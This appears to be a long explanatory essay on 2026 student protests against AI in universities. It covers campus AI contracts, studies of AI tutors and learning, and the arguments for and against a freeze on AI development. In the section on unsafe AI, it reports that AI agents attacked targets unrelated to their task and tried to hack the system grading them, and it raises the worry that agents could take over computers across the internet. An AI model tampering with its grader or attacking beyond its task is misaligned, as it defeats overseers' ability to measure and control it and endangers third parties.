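In May, protesters called on universities to stop using AI in grading, lesson planning and commencement ceremonies. Much of the earlier argument had been about students' use of AI.

Columbia had the best-documented protest. The university used an AI voice to announce graduates' names in May 2025 and again in 2026, although students and professors had urged it to stop. Protesters carried posters that read "STOP AI SLOP" and "Ain't gonna study AI no more." Michael Thaddeus, a mathematics professor, asked whether people would want an AI voice to officiate at their wedding or a relative's funeral.

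Thaddeus objected to the AI voice at commencement because he thought a ceremony exists so that people can honor other people. No experiment could prove him wrong. The AI voice has no effect on what anyone learns, and it may pronounce some names better than a dean would, but the university could easily have satisfied him by finding someone to read the names.

At the University of Central Florida, graduates and their families booed Gloria Caulfield, a real estate executive, on May 8 after she compared the rise of AI to the Industrial Revolution. Students at the University of South Carolina had been protesting against a $1.5 million partnership with OpenAI since the university signed it in 2025.

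ThePrint listed grading among the protesters' targets but gave no example of a college that graded with AI. It also reported that Northeastern students had staged protests over professors' lesson planning and demanded tuition refunds. This is probably a garbled account of a single student's complaint from the year before, which involved the same university, objection and demand.

### Northeastern's agreement with Anthropic and the tuition complaint

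In February 2025, Ella Stapleton, a senior at Northeastern, found an instruction to "expand on all areas" partway through the lecture notes for her organizational behavior class. Her professor had apparently typed it to ChatGPT and forgotten to delete it, according to *College Professors Are Turning to ChatGPT to Generate Course Materials* (Shibu, 2025). Fortune (2025) mentioned another clue, a stray citation of ChatGPT.

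Stapleton filed a formal complaint with the business school and asked for a refund of her tuition for that class, more than $8,000. She said in The Boston Globe's *The professors are using ChatGPT, and some students aren’t happy about it* that her professor had told the class not to use AI and was then "using it himself." She also complained about other aspects of his teaching. Northeastern rejected her refund request in May. The professor later admitted to using several AI tools and acknowledged he should have been more open about it.

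The charge of hypocrisy is weaker than it sounds. Students write essays to learn, so handing one to a chatbot defeats the purpose, whereas a professor writes lecture notes to help others learn, and AI could help with that if the notes are good. But the leftover instructions suggest that the professor had not read the notes carefully, and students pay partly for his judgment about what is correct and worth knowing. Stapleton would have had a fair complaint about careless notes even if a person had written them.

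On April 2, 2025, while Northeastern was considering her complaint, it became the first university design partner for Claude for Education, a version of Anthropic's AI for colleges. The university promised everyone on its 13 campuses, including professors, free access to a premium version of Claude in Northeastern Global News' *Northeastern and Anthropic to lead in responsible AI innovation in higher education*. Javed Aslam, its chief of artificial intelligence, said the goal was to be "the world's leading AI-enabled university."

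Anthropic's *Introducing Claude for Education* (2025) put the number of people at Northeastern with access to Claude at 50,000. Axios' *Northeastern University joins AI-higher ed experiment* (2025) gave separate figures for students, faculty and staff that add up to about 57,000. Both totals are for people who could use Claude, and many may never have opened it. Neither the university nor Anthropic gave a price when they announced the deal.

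Anthropic suggested that professors use Claude to write grading rubrics and give feedback on student essays. For students, it offered a "Learning mode," in which Claude asks how they would approach a problem and what evidence supports their conclusion. At launch, this mode worked only inside Projects, a feature for organizing saved conversations. A student who wanted a finished answer could presumably leave the mode off.

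Northeastern's president, Joseph Aoun, argues in his book *Robot-Proof* that colleges should teach students to understand technology and data while developing abilities that machines lack, such as creativity and cultural understanding. At a summit in London in June 2026, he said AI would call the role of humans into question and that "human centrality has to be reasserted and redefined," according to Northeastern Global News' *AI compels us to nurture our uniquely human qualities* (2026).

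Aoun's position is compatible with buying Claude for everyone, since he has never proposed keeping AI off campus. It also overlaps with Irreplaceable's hope for AI that widens human creativity. But human centrality is too general to settle the questions that students and professors face. A first-year writing teacher could cite it to justify banning Claude, because students need to find their own words, or assigning Claude, so that students learn to stay in charge of it.

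### Cal State and other universities with AI contracts

Other universities followed Northeastern within months. Syracuse University (2025) announced in September that every student, professor and staff member would get Claude, and Pittwire (2025), the University of Pittsburgh's news service, announced a similar agreement with Anthropic and Amazon Web Services in October. The California State University system, by far the biggest customer, chose OpenAI.

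Cal State's leaders wanted to make it the country's first AI-powered university system. They signed a $17 million contract without competitive bidding, then renewed it for three years at $13 million a year, according to NPR's *This big university system is embracing AI* (2026). The renewal covers 675,000 users, up from 500,000, and the system can cancel it each year with notice, a spokesperson told LAist. It costs about $19 per user per year, roughly the price of one month of ChatGPT's standard individual subscription.

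Students had little say in the first contract. Cal State signed it in January 2025, disclosed it at a trustees' meeting later that month and announced it in February. Katie Karroum, a vice president of the Cal State Student Association, learned about it from the press release, as CalMatters' *Cal State struck a deal with OpenAI* (2026) reported. Students had a chance to object before the renewal, and some joined a protest in April that called on the system not to renew, as The Orion's *CSU-wide protest against OpenAI comes to Chico State* (2026) reported. Cal State renewed the contract despite the protest.

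*Cancel ChatGPT Edu. Invest in Humans*, an Action Network petition to the system's chancellor, argues that ChatGPT Edu is a general chatbot not designed for education. It overstates the case by calling the product identical to the free version apart from privacy and security. CalMatters noted that campuses and individuals had previously paid for upgraded accounts to get around the free version's limits, and OpenAI added a study mode in July 2025 that guides students through problems. But students can switch study mode off, so the petition's main point stands.

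Canceling the contract would save $13 million a year, which could pay perhaps 100 professors, about four or five per campus. It would not stop students from using AI, because most could go back to a free chatbot. Probably the best argument for the contract is that without it, students who could afford a subscription would have better AI than their classmates.

### Policies at Colorado School of Mines, Colorado State and Florida A&M

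The Colorado School of Mines, Colorado State and Florida A&M had adopted AI less dramatically. Mines has AI champions and a Student Advisory Team, but the professor usually decides whether a student can use ChatGPT on an assignment.

Colorado State also leaves much of the decision to professors. Its teaching institute has given them advice and sample wording for their AI policies. This suits a university that teaches both poetry and machine learning, but a student taking five courses may have to follow five different sets of rules. The students at Eastern Illinois may have had a similar frustration.

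In September 2026, the Florida Board of Education approved rules on AI for public schools and state colleges, according to WFSU News' *Florida public schools and colleges are getting additional AI policies* (2026). The rules probably don't apply to Florida A&M, whose president had been promoting AI, because it belongs to the state university system, which has a separate governing board. In Florida, "state colleges" are the former community colleges and similar institutions.

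The University of Chicago banned technology in its Core classes, which all undergraduates take, while giving the whole university access to Claude (Gable, 2026, *The Value of the Humanities Is the Human*). Agnes Scott College in Georgia requires a class about AI. For *‘Question of our time’*, Armesto (2026) watched about 30 first-year students take it in September and reported that Georgia colleges adding such requirements were also looking for ways to protect critical thinking.

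### A chatbot and a tutor in Turkish math classes

The most useful experiment on the students' worry compared two kinds of AI. For *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues studied nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey in the fall of 2023. They randomly assigned whole classes to one of three groups for four 90-minute math sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the students practiced and then took an exam without books or AI.

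During practice, one group had only their textbooks and notes. Another also had an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The last group had a tutor based on the same model, but the researchers had given it the correct solution to each problem, along with teachers' advice on common mistakes and hints, and told it not to give the answer away. The table compares each AI group with the group without AI.

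| Help during practice | Score on practice problems | Score on exam without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutor that gave hints | 127% higher | About the same |

If the textbook group had averaged 60 points on the exam, a score 17 percent lower would be about 50. Many students with the ordinary chatbot had just asked it for the answer. They also didn't realize they had learned less, so a college can't rely on students to notice the problem.

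The ordinary chatbot solved only about half of the problems, which may have confused some students. Today's models would make far fewer mistakes on high school math. That should raise practice scores but might lower exam scores, because students would have even less reason to check the work.

Students who used the tutor scored more than twice as high in practice as students with a textbook, but did no better on the exam. The tutor's design prevented the harm without producing a measurable benefit.

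### The Harvard physics trial

An AI tutor did produce a large benefit at Harvard. *AI Tutoring Outperforms In-Class Active Learning* (2025), by Greg Kestin and colleagues, reports on 194 students in an introductory physics course, also in the fall of 2023. Over two weeks, the class covered surface tension and then fluid flow. Half of the students learned the first topic at home with an AI tutor and the second in class, and the other half did the reverse. Because each student tried both methods, a difference in physics ability between the groups was less likely to explain the result.

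The class was a demanding comparison because students worked through problems in groups with help from instructors, a method that usually teaches more than a lecture does. The median score rose from 2.75 before the lessons to 3.5 for students who had been in class and 4.5 for those who had used the tutor, a gain more than twice as large. Students using the tutor typically spent 49 minutes on the lesson, compared with 60 minutes in class.

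Kestin and his colleagues built the tutor for these lessons. They gave it worked solutions and instructed it to reveal one step at a time, giving students time to think before it continued. Students could take as long as they needed on a hard step, which is impossible in a class that moves at one pace.

However, the students took the test right after each lesson, so nobody knows how much they remembered in December. The study also covered only two lessons, so the novelty of the tutor may have affected the results. And Harvard students who chose a physics course are more likely than most students to answer a tutor's questions instead of looking for a way around them.

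### Essays and brain activity at MIT

Marks was worried about essays, and the best-known study of AI and essays involved students from some of the colleges that organizers hoped would join the Boston rally. For *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Nataliya Kosmyna of the MIT Media Lab and colleagues recruited 54 people from MIT, Wellesley, Harvard, Tufts and Northeastern. In each of three sessions, participants had 20 minutes to write an essay on a question from the SAT, the college entrance exam. One group used ChatGPT, another used a search engine, and the third used neither. All of them wore caps that recorded electrical activity in their brains.

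The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connections between brain regions, and the group with no tools showed the strongest. After the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users had trouble quoting from the essay they had just finished, compared with two of 18 in each of the other groups. People can hardly remember sentences they did not write, so this result shows how little of the work some ChatGPT users had done.

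The study does not show that ChatGPT damages the brain, though news reports often presented it as proof of this. Brain activity also falls when someone uses a calculator, and that may not harm them. The researchers did not test whether anyone became a worse writer.

A fourth session came closer to doing so, because the ChatGPT users wrote without help. Their brain connections were weaker than the no-tool group's had been in earlier sessions. But only 18 people returned, nine from each group, and the no-tool writers had practiced this task more often. The study offers some support for Marks's fear about effort but almost none for her claim about ability.

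### Studies from 2026

Anthropic, which sells Claude to colleges, published some of the stronger evidence for using it carefully. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 programmers, most of them junior, to complete tasks with a software library they didn't know. A randomly chosen half had an AI assistant that could write the code. On a quiz afterward, that half averaged 50 percent, compared with 67 percent for the others. The assistant saved only about two minutes, a difference that could easily have been chance.

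Some of the AI users did well on the quiz. Those who asked the assistant to explain ideas, or who questioned the code it gave them, generally scored higher than those who handed it the whole task. But people chose their own approach, and more curious programmers may have both asked more questions and learned more.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), by Grace Liu and colleagues, reports experiments with 1,222 people on tasks such as fractions and reading comprehension. Participants who lost access to an AI assistant after only about ten minutes then solved fewer problems and gave up more often than people who had worked alone throughout. Some may have been annoyed at losing the assistant, a reaction that would wear off, but even a temporary drop in persistence could hurt a student in a handwritten exam.

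*‘Cognitive surrender’* (Carapezza, 2026), a GBH story from September, is about whether college students who use AI are learning. The phrase comes from Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the University of Pennsylvania, who use it to mean accepting an AI's answer without thinking it over. In their study, *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), people solved logic puzzles and could consult a chatbot that the researchers had secretly set to be wrong some of the time. Most of those who consulted it accepted its wrong answers. The study measured judgment rather than learning, but a student who accepts wrong answers will also learn wrong things.

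*Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026), by Angel Chung, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, reports the most encouraging result, from a longer trial that followed about 770 high school students in Taipei through five months of learning to program. All of them had an AI tutor. For some, software also chose each practice problem to match the student's progress, while the rest worked through a fixed sequence. The students with personalized problems scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a final exam taken without AI, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 56th. That gain is useful but far smaller than the one in the two Harvard lessons. Because every student had an AI tutor, the trial can't show whether they would have learned more or less without one.

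### Why answers and hints have different effects

Suppose a physics student has to calculate how fast water flows where a pipe narrows. She asks an ordinary chatbot, which gives her the right equation, puts in the numbers and explains each line. The explanation makes sense, so she believes she could solve the problem herself. On the exam she has to choose the equation, which she has never practiced.

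A tutor that withholds the answer might ask her what stays the same along the pipe. She guesses the pressure. The tutor points out that the same amount of water has to pass every point each second and asks what this means for the speed. She has to correct her own mistake and work out the next step. This takes longer and feels worse, but the exam requires the same kind of thinking.

Psychologists knew long before chatbots that people remember more when they produce an answer than when they read one. A friend who does a student's homework causes the same problem as a chatbot, but few students have a friend who knows every subject and is available at any hour.

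Hints partly explain why the Harvard tutor beat a good class while the Turkish one only matched a textbook, but the studies also differed in other ways. The Harvard students learned new material from the tutor at their own pace. The Turkish students had just heard a teacher review the topic and used the tutor only for practice, so it had less to add. The Harvard students were also older and more highly selected.

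Both tutors had a correct solution to each problem, prepared by a teacher or researcher, which a campus-wide license doesn't provide. These solutions matter less with today's models, which make fewer mistakes, but the models still lack information about what a particular professor wants students to practice. The Turkish students also worked in class, where a teacher could see them. A college student in a dormitory who gets tired of a tutor's questions can open another chatbot and ask for the answer.

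### What this means for the three positions

The case for keeping AI out of teaching is strongest in courses that teach a basic skill, such as writing an argument or a first computer program. In those courses, the chatbots that students already have can do harm that students may not notice. Chicago's ban in Core classes fits this evidence well, but a college-wide ban does not, because it would also rule out a tutor like Harvard's. A college-wide ban would also be hard to enforce outside class, because AI-text detectors make mistakes and many students would ignore the rule. The Stanford students' request for in-class quizzes is more practical, because a quiz gives everyone a reason to learn the material however they study at home.

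The evidence best supports the students who want slower adoption under rules, because the effect of AI depends so much on its design and on the task. None of these experiments tested what Northeastern, Syracuse or Cal State bought, which was access for everyone to a general AI model with an optional teaching mode, so Kestin's results are not evidence for those contracts. A college could try an AI tutor in a few sections of a large course, give every section the same exam without AI, and expand the tutor's use only if students who had it learned more. Cal State's right to cancel each year would be more useful if the university ran such trials and published the results before deciding whether to continue. Rules should also cover professors, starting with a requirement to tell students when they use AI in teaching, which Stapleton's professor did not do.

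The programmers who asked for explanations give some reason to think that teaching students to use AI well could work, but none of these studies tested a class like the one at Agnes Scott. Such a class could tell students about the Turkish experiment, which might persuade some of them to ask for hints. Others will know they should struggle with an essay themselves but may still turn to a chatbot when it's due at midnight. A freshman who can't yet write well also has little basis for judging what a chatbot gives her, so colleges that want graduates to use AI well may have to start by making them write without it.

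## What a freeze would and would not change for students

A freeze on AI development would mainly address the danger that companies lose control of future AI systems. It would affect jobs, surveillance and coursework much less, because employers, police departments and colleges would keep the models they already have.

### Hiring, cameras and coursework

If Congress had frozen AI development on October 20, an insurance company could still have bought a coding agent that afternoon instead of hiring a junior programmer. Many companies were only starting to use such agents, so entry-level hiring could have kept falling for years without any new models. A freeze would have kept agents from moving on to harder work, but that would have done little for Ryan Dolinsky, who was about to graduate. A freshman such as Quincy Aust could have chosen a field that agents were bad at and expected them to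 stay bad at it while the freeze lasted.

A freeze might make the job market worse at first, because companies could use the idle chips to sell more of their existing AI. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a similar shift to slow development. In its example, an AI company cuts the share of its computing power used to make models more capable from 64 to 19 percent, and raises the share that serves customers from 19 to 51 percent. The figures are only an illustration, but a company with nearly three times as much capacity to sell would probably lower its prices, leaving Dolinsky to compete with cheaper agents.

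Labor rules could help beginners more directly than a freeze. A state could pay part of a trainee's wages, or a union could bargain for a minimum number of junior jobs. In August, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, started feedback sessions for workers affected by AI, according to News 12. The sessions are a modest start, but they didn't require Congress to freeze AI training first.

Of students' worries, a freeze would address surveillance the least. MIT could still turn on its cameras' analysis functions, police could still search license plate reader records, and proctoring software would still film students in their bedrooms. One small benefit is likely: companies that make AI-text detectors would no longer have to keep up with new chatbots, which might lead to fewer false accusations. Students who want less surveillance need limits on how long police and colleges keep recordings and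 on who can search them.

A freeze would also leave AI in coursework. The chatbot that lowered exam scores in the Turkish experiment ran on GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, so a freeze that month would have come too late to prevent the problem. Schools can act on their own, as New York City did in early September when it banned generative AI for students through eighth grade.

One real advantage of a freeze is that colleges would have time to test what they buy. The programming trial in Taipei lasted five months. If a college ran a trial that long now, its students might switch to a newer model before it ended, and the college would have to guess whether the results still applied.

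### Unsafe AI, concentrated power and data centers

A freeze is much better suited to the fear of uncontrollable AI, because that fear is mostly about models that nobody has built yet. Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), described how OpenAI's agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task that summer and tried to hack the system that graded them. The damage was minimal, but he worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

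If he is right, a freeze on the schedule in Irreplaceable's plan would come too late to prevent the danger. His six to twelve months, counted from September 2026, end by September 2027, but the plan has Congress passing a law in 2029. A freeze would also leave in use the kind of agents that carried out the summer's attacks, so companies would still need to restrict what those agents can reach.

Researchers would also need something useful to do during a freeze. Amodei wrote that a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out an attack. Studying their dangers then, he wrote, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models are worth studying, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His argument supports a slowdown now, but by the same reasoning a long freeze might become less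 useful, because researchers who could study only the models of 2026 might learn less and less about later ones.

Signs outside OpenAI's office read "We Didn't Elect Big Tech," KQED reported, and the MIT workshop's stated aim was to help people bring AI "under public control." A freeze imposed by Congress would show that elected officials can stop these companies. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objected that Amodei's company was winning the race he proposed to slow, and questioned whether the industry should police itself. The students' demand avoids that problem better than Amodei's plan does.

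A freeze would not take power away from the companies that already have it. OpenAI and Anthropic would keep their customers and their best models, and if the rule covered everyone, no newcomer could legally train a better one. Antitrust law and taxes would do more to spread the power and the money. In June, Sanders introduced a bill to create a public wealth fund, financed by a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Such a fund would come much closer to the "shared benefits" in the MIT demand than a freeze would by itself.

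Other signs in San Francisco read "Water For People, Not Data Centers." *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Arman Shehabi and colleagues, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, 2024) estimates that data centers of all kinds, including many that do no AI work, used about 4.4 percent of American electricity in 2023. They directly used about 17 billion gallons of water, a tiny share of the national total, but one large data center's water use can matter a great deal in a dry town.

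A freeze would save the electricity and water used for training only if the chips then sat idle. If companies used them to serve customers instead, the data centers would need about as much power and cooling as before. With no larger models to train, companies might build fewer data centers, so people near planned sites could benefit more than people near existing ones. Cities can help both groups by limiting how much water data centers use, and states can help by making the owners pay for new power lines.

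### Whether a freeze would buy time and bargaining power

Supporters can accept most of this and still want a freeze. KQED reported that the protesters wanted a pause so that the public and Congress could set guardrails for using AI as well as developing it. Lawmakers usually take years to write rules, and by the time they finish a law about chatbots, employers may have moved on to agents. Amodei, who opposes a full stop, agreed that more time for public debate would be good.

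A freeze could also give the public something to bargain with. AI companies have promised investors better models, and every month without one would cost them money. To end the freeze, they might accept rules on hiring or surveillance that they would otherwise fight.

That works only if the conditions for ending the freeze include those rules. In the MIT wording, the condition is a plan for safety, public oversight and shared benefits. A government could produce such a plan without mentioning trainee programmers, campus cameras or essays, and the students would have used their leverage on other people's priorities. Companies that could still sell their current models would also be in less of a hurry.

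A freeze would also need a majority in Congress, and a majority strong enough to halt the country's most valuable new industry could presumably pass a privacy law directly. A better argument for demanding a freeze may be that the demand builds such a majority, even if Congress never enacts a freeze. The nuclear freeze that protesters sought in the 1980s never took effect, though the House of Representatives passed a nonbinding resolution for it in 1983. Four years later, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty that eliminated a class of missiles. Historians disagree about how much credit the protesters deserve.

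A federal law on frontier AI might override state and local rules, which would provide much of the help for students. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, argued that federal law should set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agreed about the most advanced models but saw room for federal law to override states on more ordinary matters, such as deepfakes and child safety. Rules on proctoring or hiring software could easily be treated as ordinary matters too.

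### Foreign competitors and the talks with China

*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that President Trump opposes slowing AI because he fears that China would gain an advantage. Amodei, who shares part of this worry, wrote in November that stopping or pausing AI was "both infeasible and undesirable," partly because authoritarian states must not build it first.

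Sanders replied that Reagan had negotiated with a communist and that an American president could do it again. Amodei himself argued that the United States has other ways to slow China down and enough of a lead to afford reasonable precautions, and Mowshowitz agreed. The lead would probably cover a short pause as well. But if American companies are a year ahead, a freeze that only they obey would use up the lead in about a year, perhaps slightly longer if export controls keep the best chips out of China. Irreplaceable's timetable runs for more than three years, so it would need China to take part.

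The two governments did talk about AI that autumn. Xi Jinping came to the White House on September 24 and called for AI to stay under human control, while Trump resisted curbs, as reported in The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). They agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). (The White House also said they had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence," the very thing Sanders wants to ban.)

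Trump and Xi met again in November, at a summit of Pacific countries in Shenzhen. Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI, and Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A week later, Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) noted that neither government had explained how this would work.

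None of this brings a joint freeze much closer. A rule that keeps a human involved in military strikes limits only how AI is deployed, so both countries could follow it while training new models as fast as they liked. The safety channel is more useful, since governments that tell each other about accidents may learn to trust each other on harder questions. Xi's public position leaves more room for a deal than people who raise the objection about China usually assume, though he gives up little by calling for restraint when American companies are ahead.

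### Whether anyone could check

Inspectors can count missile silos from satellite pictures, but a picture of a data center won't show whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions. To find out, inspectors would have to see the companies' records or work inside the buildings.

Larsen and Dean propose that AI companies regularly disclose how they use their computing power and that an independent auditor check the figures. Amodei wants outside evaluators to have the same access as employees, much as some bank supervisors work inside the banks they oversee. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests three things for them to monitor: how much AI research AI itself does, how well people oversee AI agents, and where the computing power goes.

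An early trial of deep access had mixed results. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up research at the company. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore had to trust METR on many points. METR and Anthropic researchers were also unsure how to interpret much of the hidden evidence. Checking a freeze should be easier in one respect, because an inspector would mainly need to know whether a company was training a new model, not how quickly its research was going.

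Secret projects are a bigger difficulty. Many plans for an international pause assume that powerful models need so much computing power that nobody could hide the training. On December 4, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, weakened that assumption. Most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that set performance records, took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

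Doing 10<sup>26</sup> operations still takes a lot of computing. An H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, can do about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second at full speed. At 40 percent of that speed, a company would need about 29,000 of them to do 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 100 days. A basement could not hold that many chips, but an ordinary large data center could, and a government could disguise their purpose.

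The figure alarmed some supporters of a pause. On the forum LessWrong, the user backslashN called it "really bad news" for agreements that rely on tracking computing power (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026). Vladimir Nesov replied that Kaplan had written about most of the year's models, not all, and that the strongest had probably needed more computing power. Inspectors might therefore still catch the most dangerous projects. But as training methods improve, the same result takes fewer chips each year, so a freeze would become harder to enforce the longer it lasted.

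### Improving products without larger training runs

A company can make a model much more useful without making it larger. Pretraining loss measures a model's errors after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. Kaplan noted that reinforcement learning, the later stage that rewards good answers, does not affect this number.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November that companies adopt common limits based partly on loss. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan welcomed the idea but warned that loss has drawbacks as a limit. Three of Anthropic's older models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's index of capabilities, Radar Digital reported. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than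 its o3 model but scored 137 to o3's 149.

Anthropic built the index and has an obvious interest in how anyone limits its models. The companies also measure loss on different text. Still, the comparisons between models from the same company support Kaplan's point quite well, and one of the two companies is his competitor.

A freeze that covered only pretraining, or only very large training runs, would therefore leave room for agents to improve. Kaplan also warned that a limit on pretraining alone could push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which has its own safety risks. California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A freeze with the same threshold would have exempted most of the Claude models released in 2026.

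Supporters can answer that the problem is the threshold, not the freeze. A law could prohibit any training that makes a general AI model more capable, whatever the method. Anthropic proposes judging models by what they can do, whether they can escape monitoring, and how much they contribute to building new AI, and placing independent evaluators inside the companies. A freeze could use the same tests. It would still have trouble covering software that makes an unchanged model more useful, which may be the progress that matters most to someone applying for a junior programming job.

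### Delayed medical and scientific benefits

Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of an illness that became curable a few years later, so he has thought about the harm a delay can do. If his forecast is right, a one-year freeze could lead to many deaths from diseases that would otherwise have been cured in time.

The forecast comes from a man whose company sells AI, and drugs still have to go through trials that a better model can't shorten much. Scientists could keep using existing models during a freeze, and a sensible law would exempt small models built for medical research. If a catastrophe is a serious possibility, waiting a year for a cure may be worth it, because the cure would still come.

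These replies are good for a short freeze but get weaker the longer it lasts. Amodei accepts some delay in exchange for safety. He and the students mainly disagree about how much delay to accept, and the students' demand has no upper limit.

### What Americans think about slowing AI

Sixty-four percent of American adults think AI is developing too fast, and only 8 percent think it is developing too slowly, according to a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, summarized in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026). Seventy-six percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans said it was developing too fast.

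The pollsters interviewed 2,140 adults from September 24 to 28, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. They published the results 12 days before the walkouts, so the poll can't show whether the protests changed anyone's mind. The pollsters also asked about speed, not about a freeze, and someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may want it to slow down without wanting it to stop.

Ortutay and Sanders reported that people under 30 were more concerned than people over 60. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many said so about protecting workers. About half said the same about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China. The public therefore seems to want both what a freeze might do and what labor rules might do, and it is less persuaded than Trump is by the main argument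 against a freeze.

Thirty-nine percent of voters trusted neither party to handle AI well, and only 31 percent approved of how Trump was handling it.

### Companies, Congress and students after October 20

By early December, the leading AI companies had moved toward slowing down but not stopping. In his November 30 essay, Amodei proposed a five-part law that included outside testing and a speed limit on using AI to improve AI. Anthropic would begin by waiting 14 days before putting a new frontier model to work on the next one, and it had put off pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Parekh (2026) pointed out in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* that the wait Amodei wants in law is 60 to 90 days. Anthropic was therefore holding itself to a much weaker rule than the one it recommended.

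Amodei presented these steps as a continuation of his September essay, which came out more than five weeks before the walkouts, so the steps can't be counted as a victory for the students. A six-week delay is also very different from a halt that lasts until the public approves a plan.

The proposal in Congress closest to the students' demand also predated the walkouts. Cappelletti reported on September 23 that Sanders and Casar were unveiling their bill with the support of several employees of AI companies. It would pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had rules in place, and advanced systems would then need approval before release. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, lists penalties of up to 20 years in prison for people and the "corporate death penalty" for companies.

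The bill could affect jobs more than a simple freeze would, because it would ban the deployment of superintelligence as well as its development. The summary defines superintelligence partly as AI that can match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks. A strict regulator might decide that some agents already on the market meet that definition and order companies to withdraw them. The sponsors may not have intended this, and companies would fight it in court.

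Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Democrats will control both houses from January, as Parekh noted in December, but the bill will expire with the old Congress, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Trump could then veto it, and overriding him would take two-thirds of each house. A freeze before 2029 is therefore unlikely unless he changes his mind.

Colleges and students could act more freely. MIT dropped the idea of using AI with its security cameras, though the walkout probably had little to do with it. Students in New Mexico walked out over data centers a week later. In November, students at Stanford asked for in-class quizzes, and students at Eastern Illinois asked for faculty rules on AI. A Stanford professor can add in-class quizzes next semester, whatever Congress does about new models.
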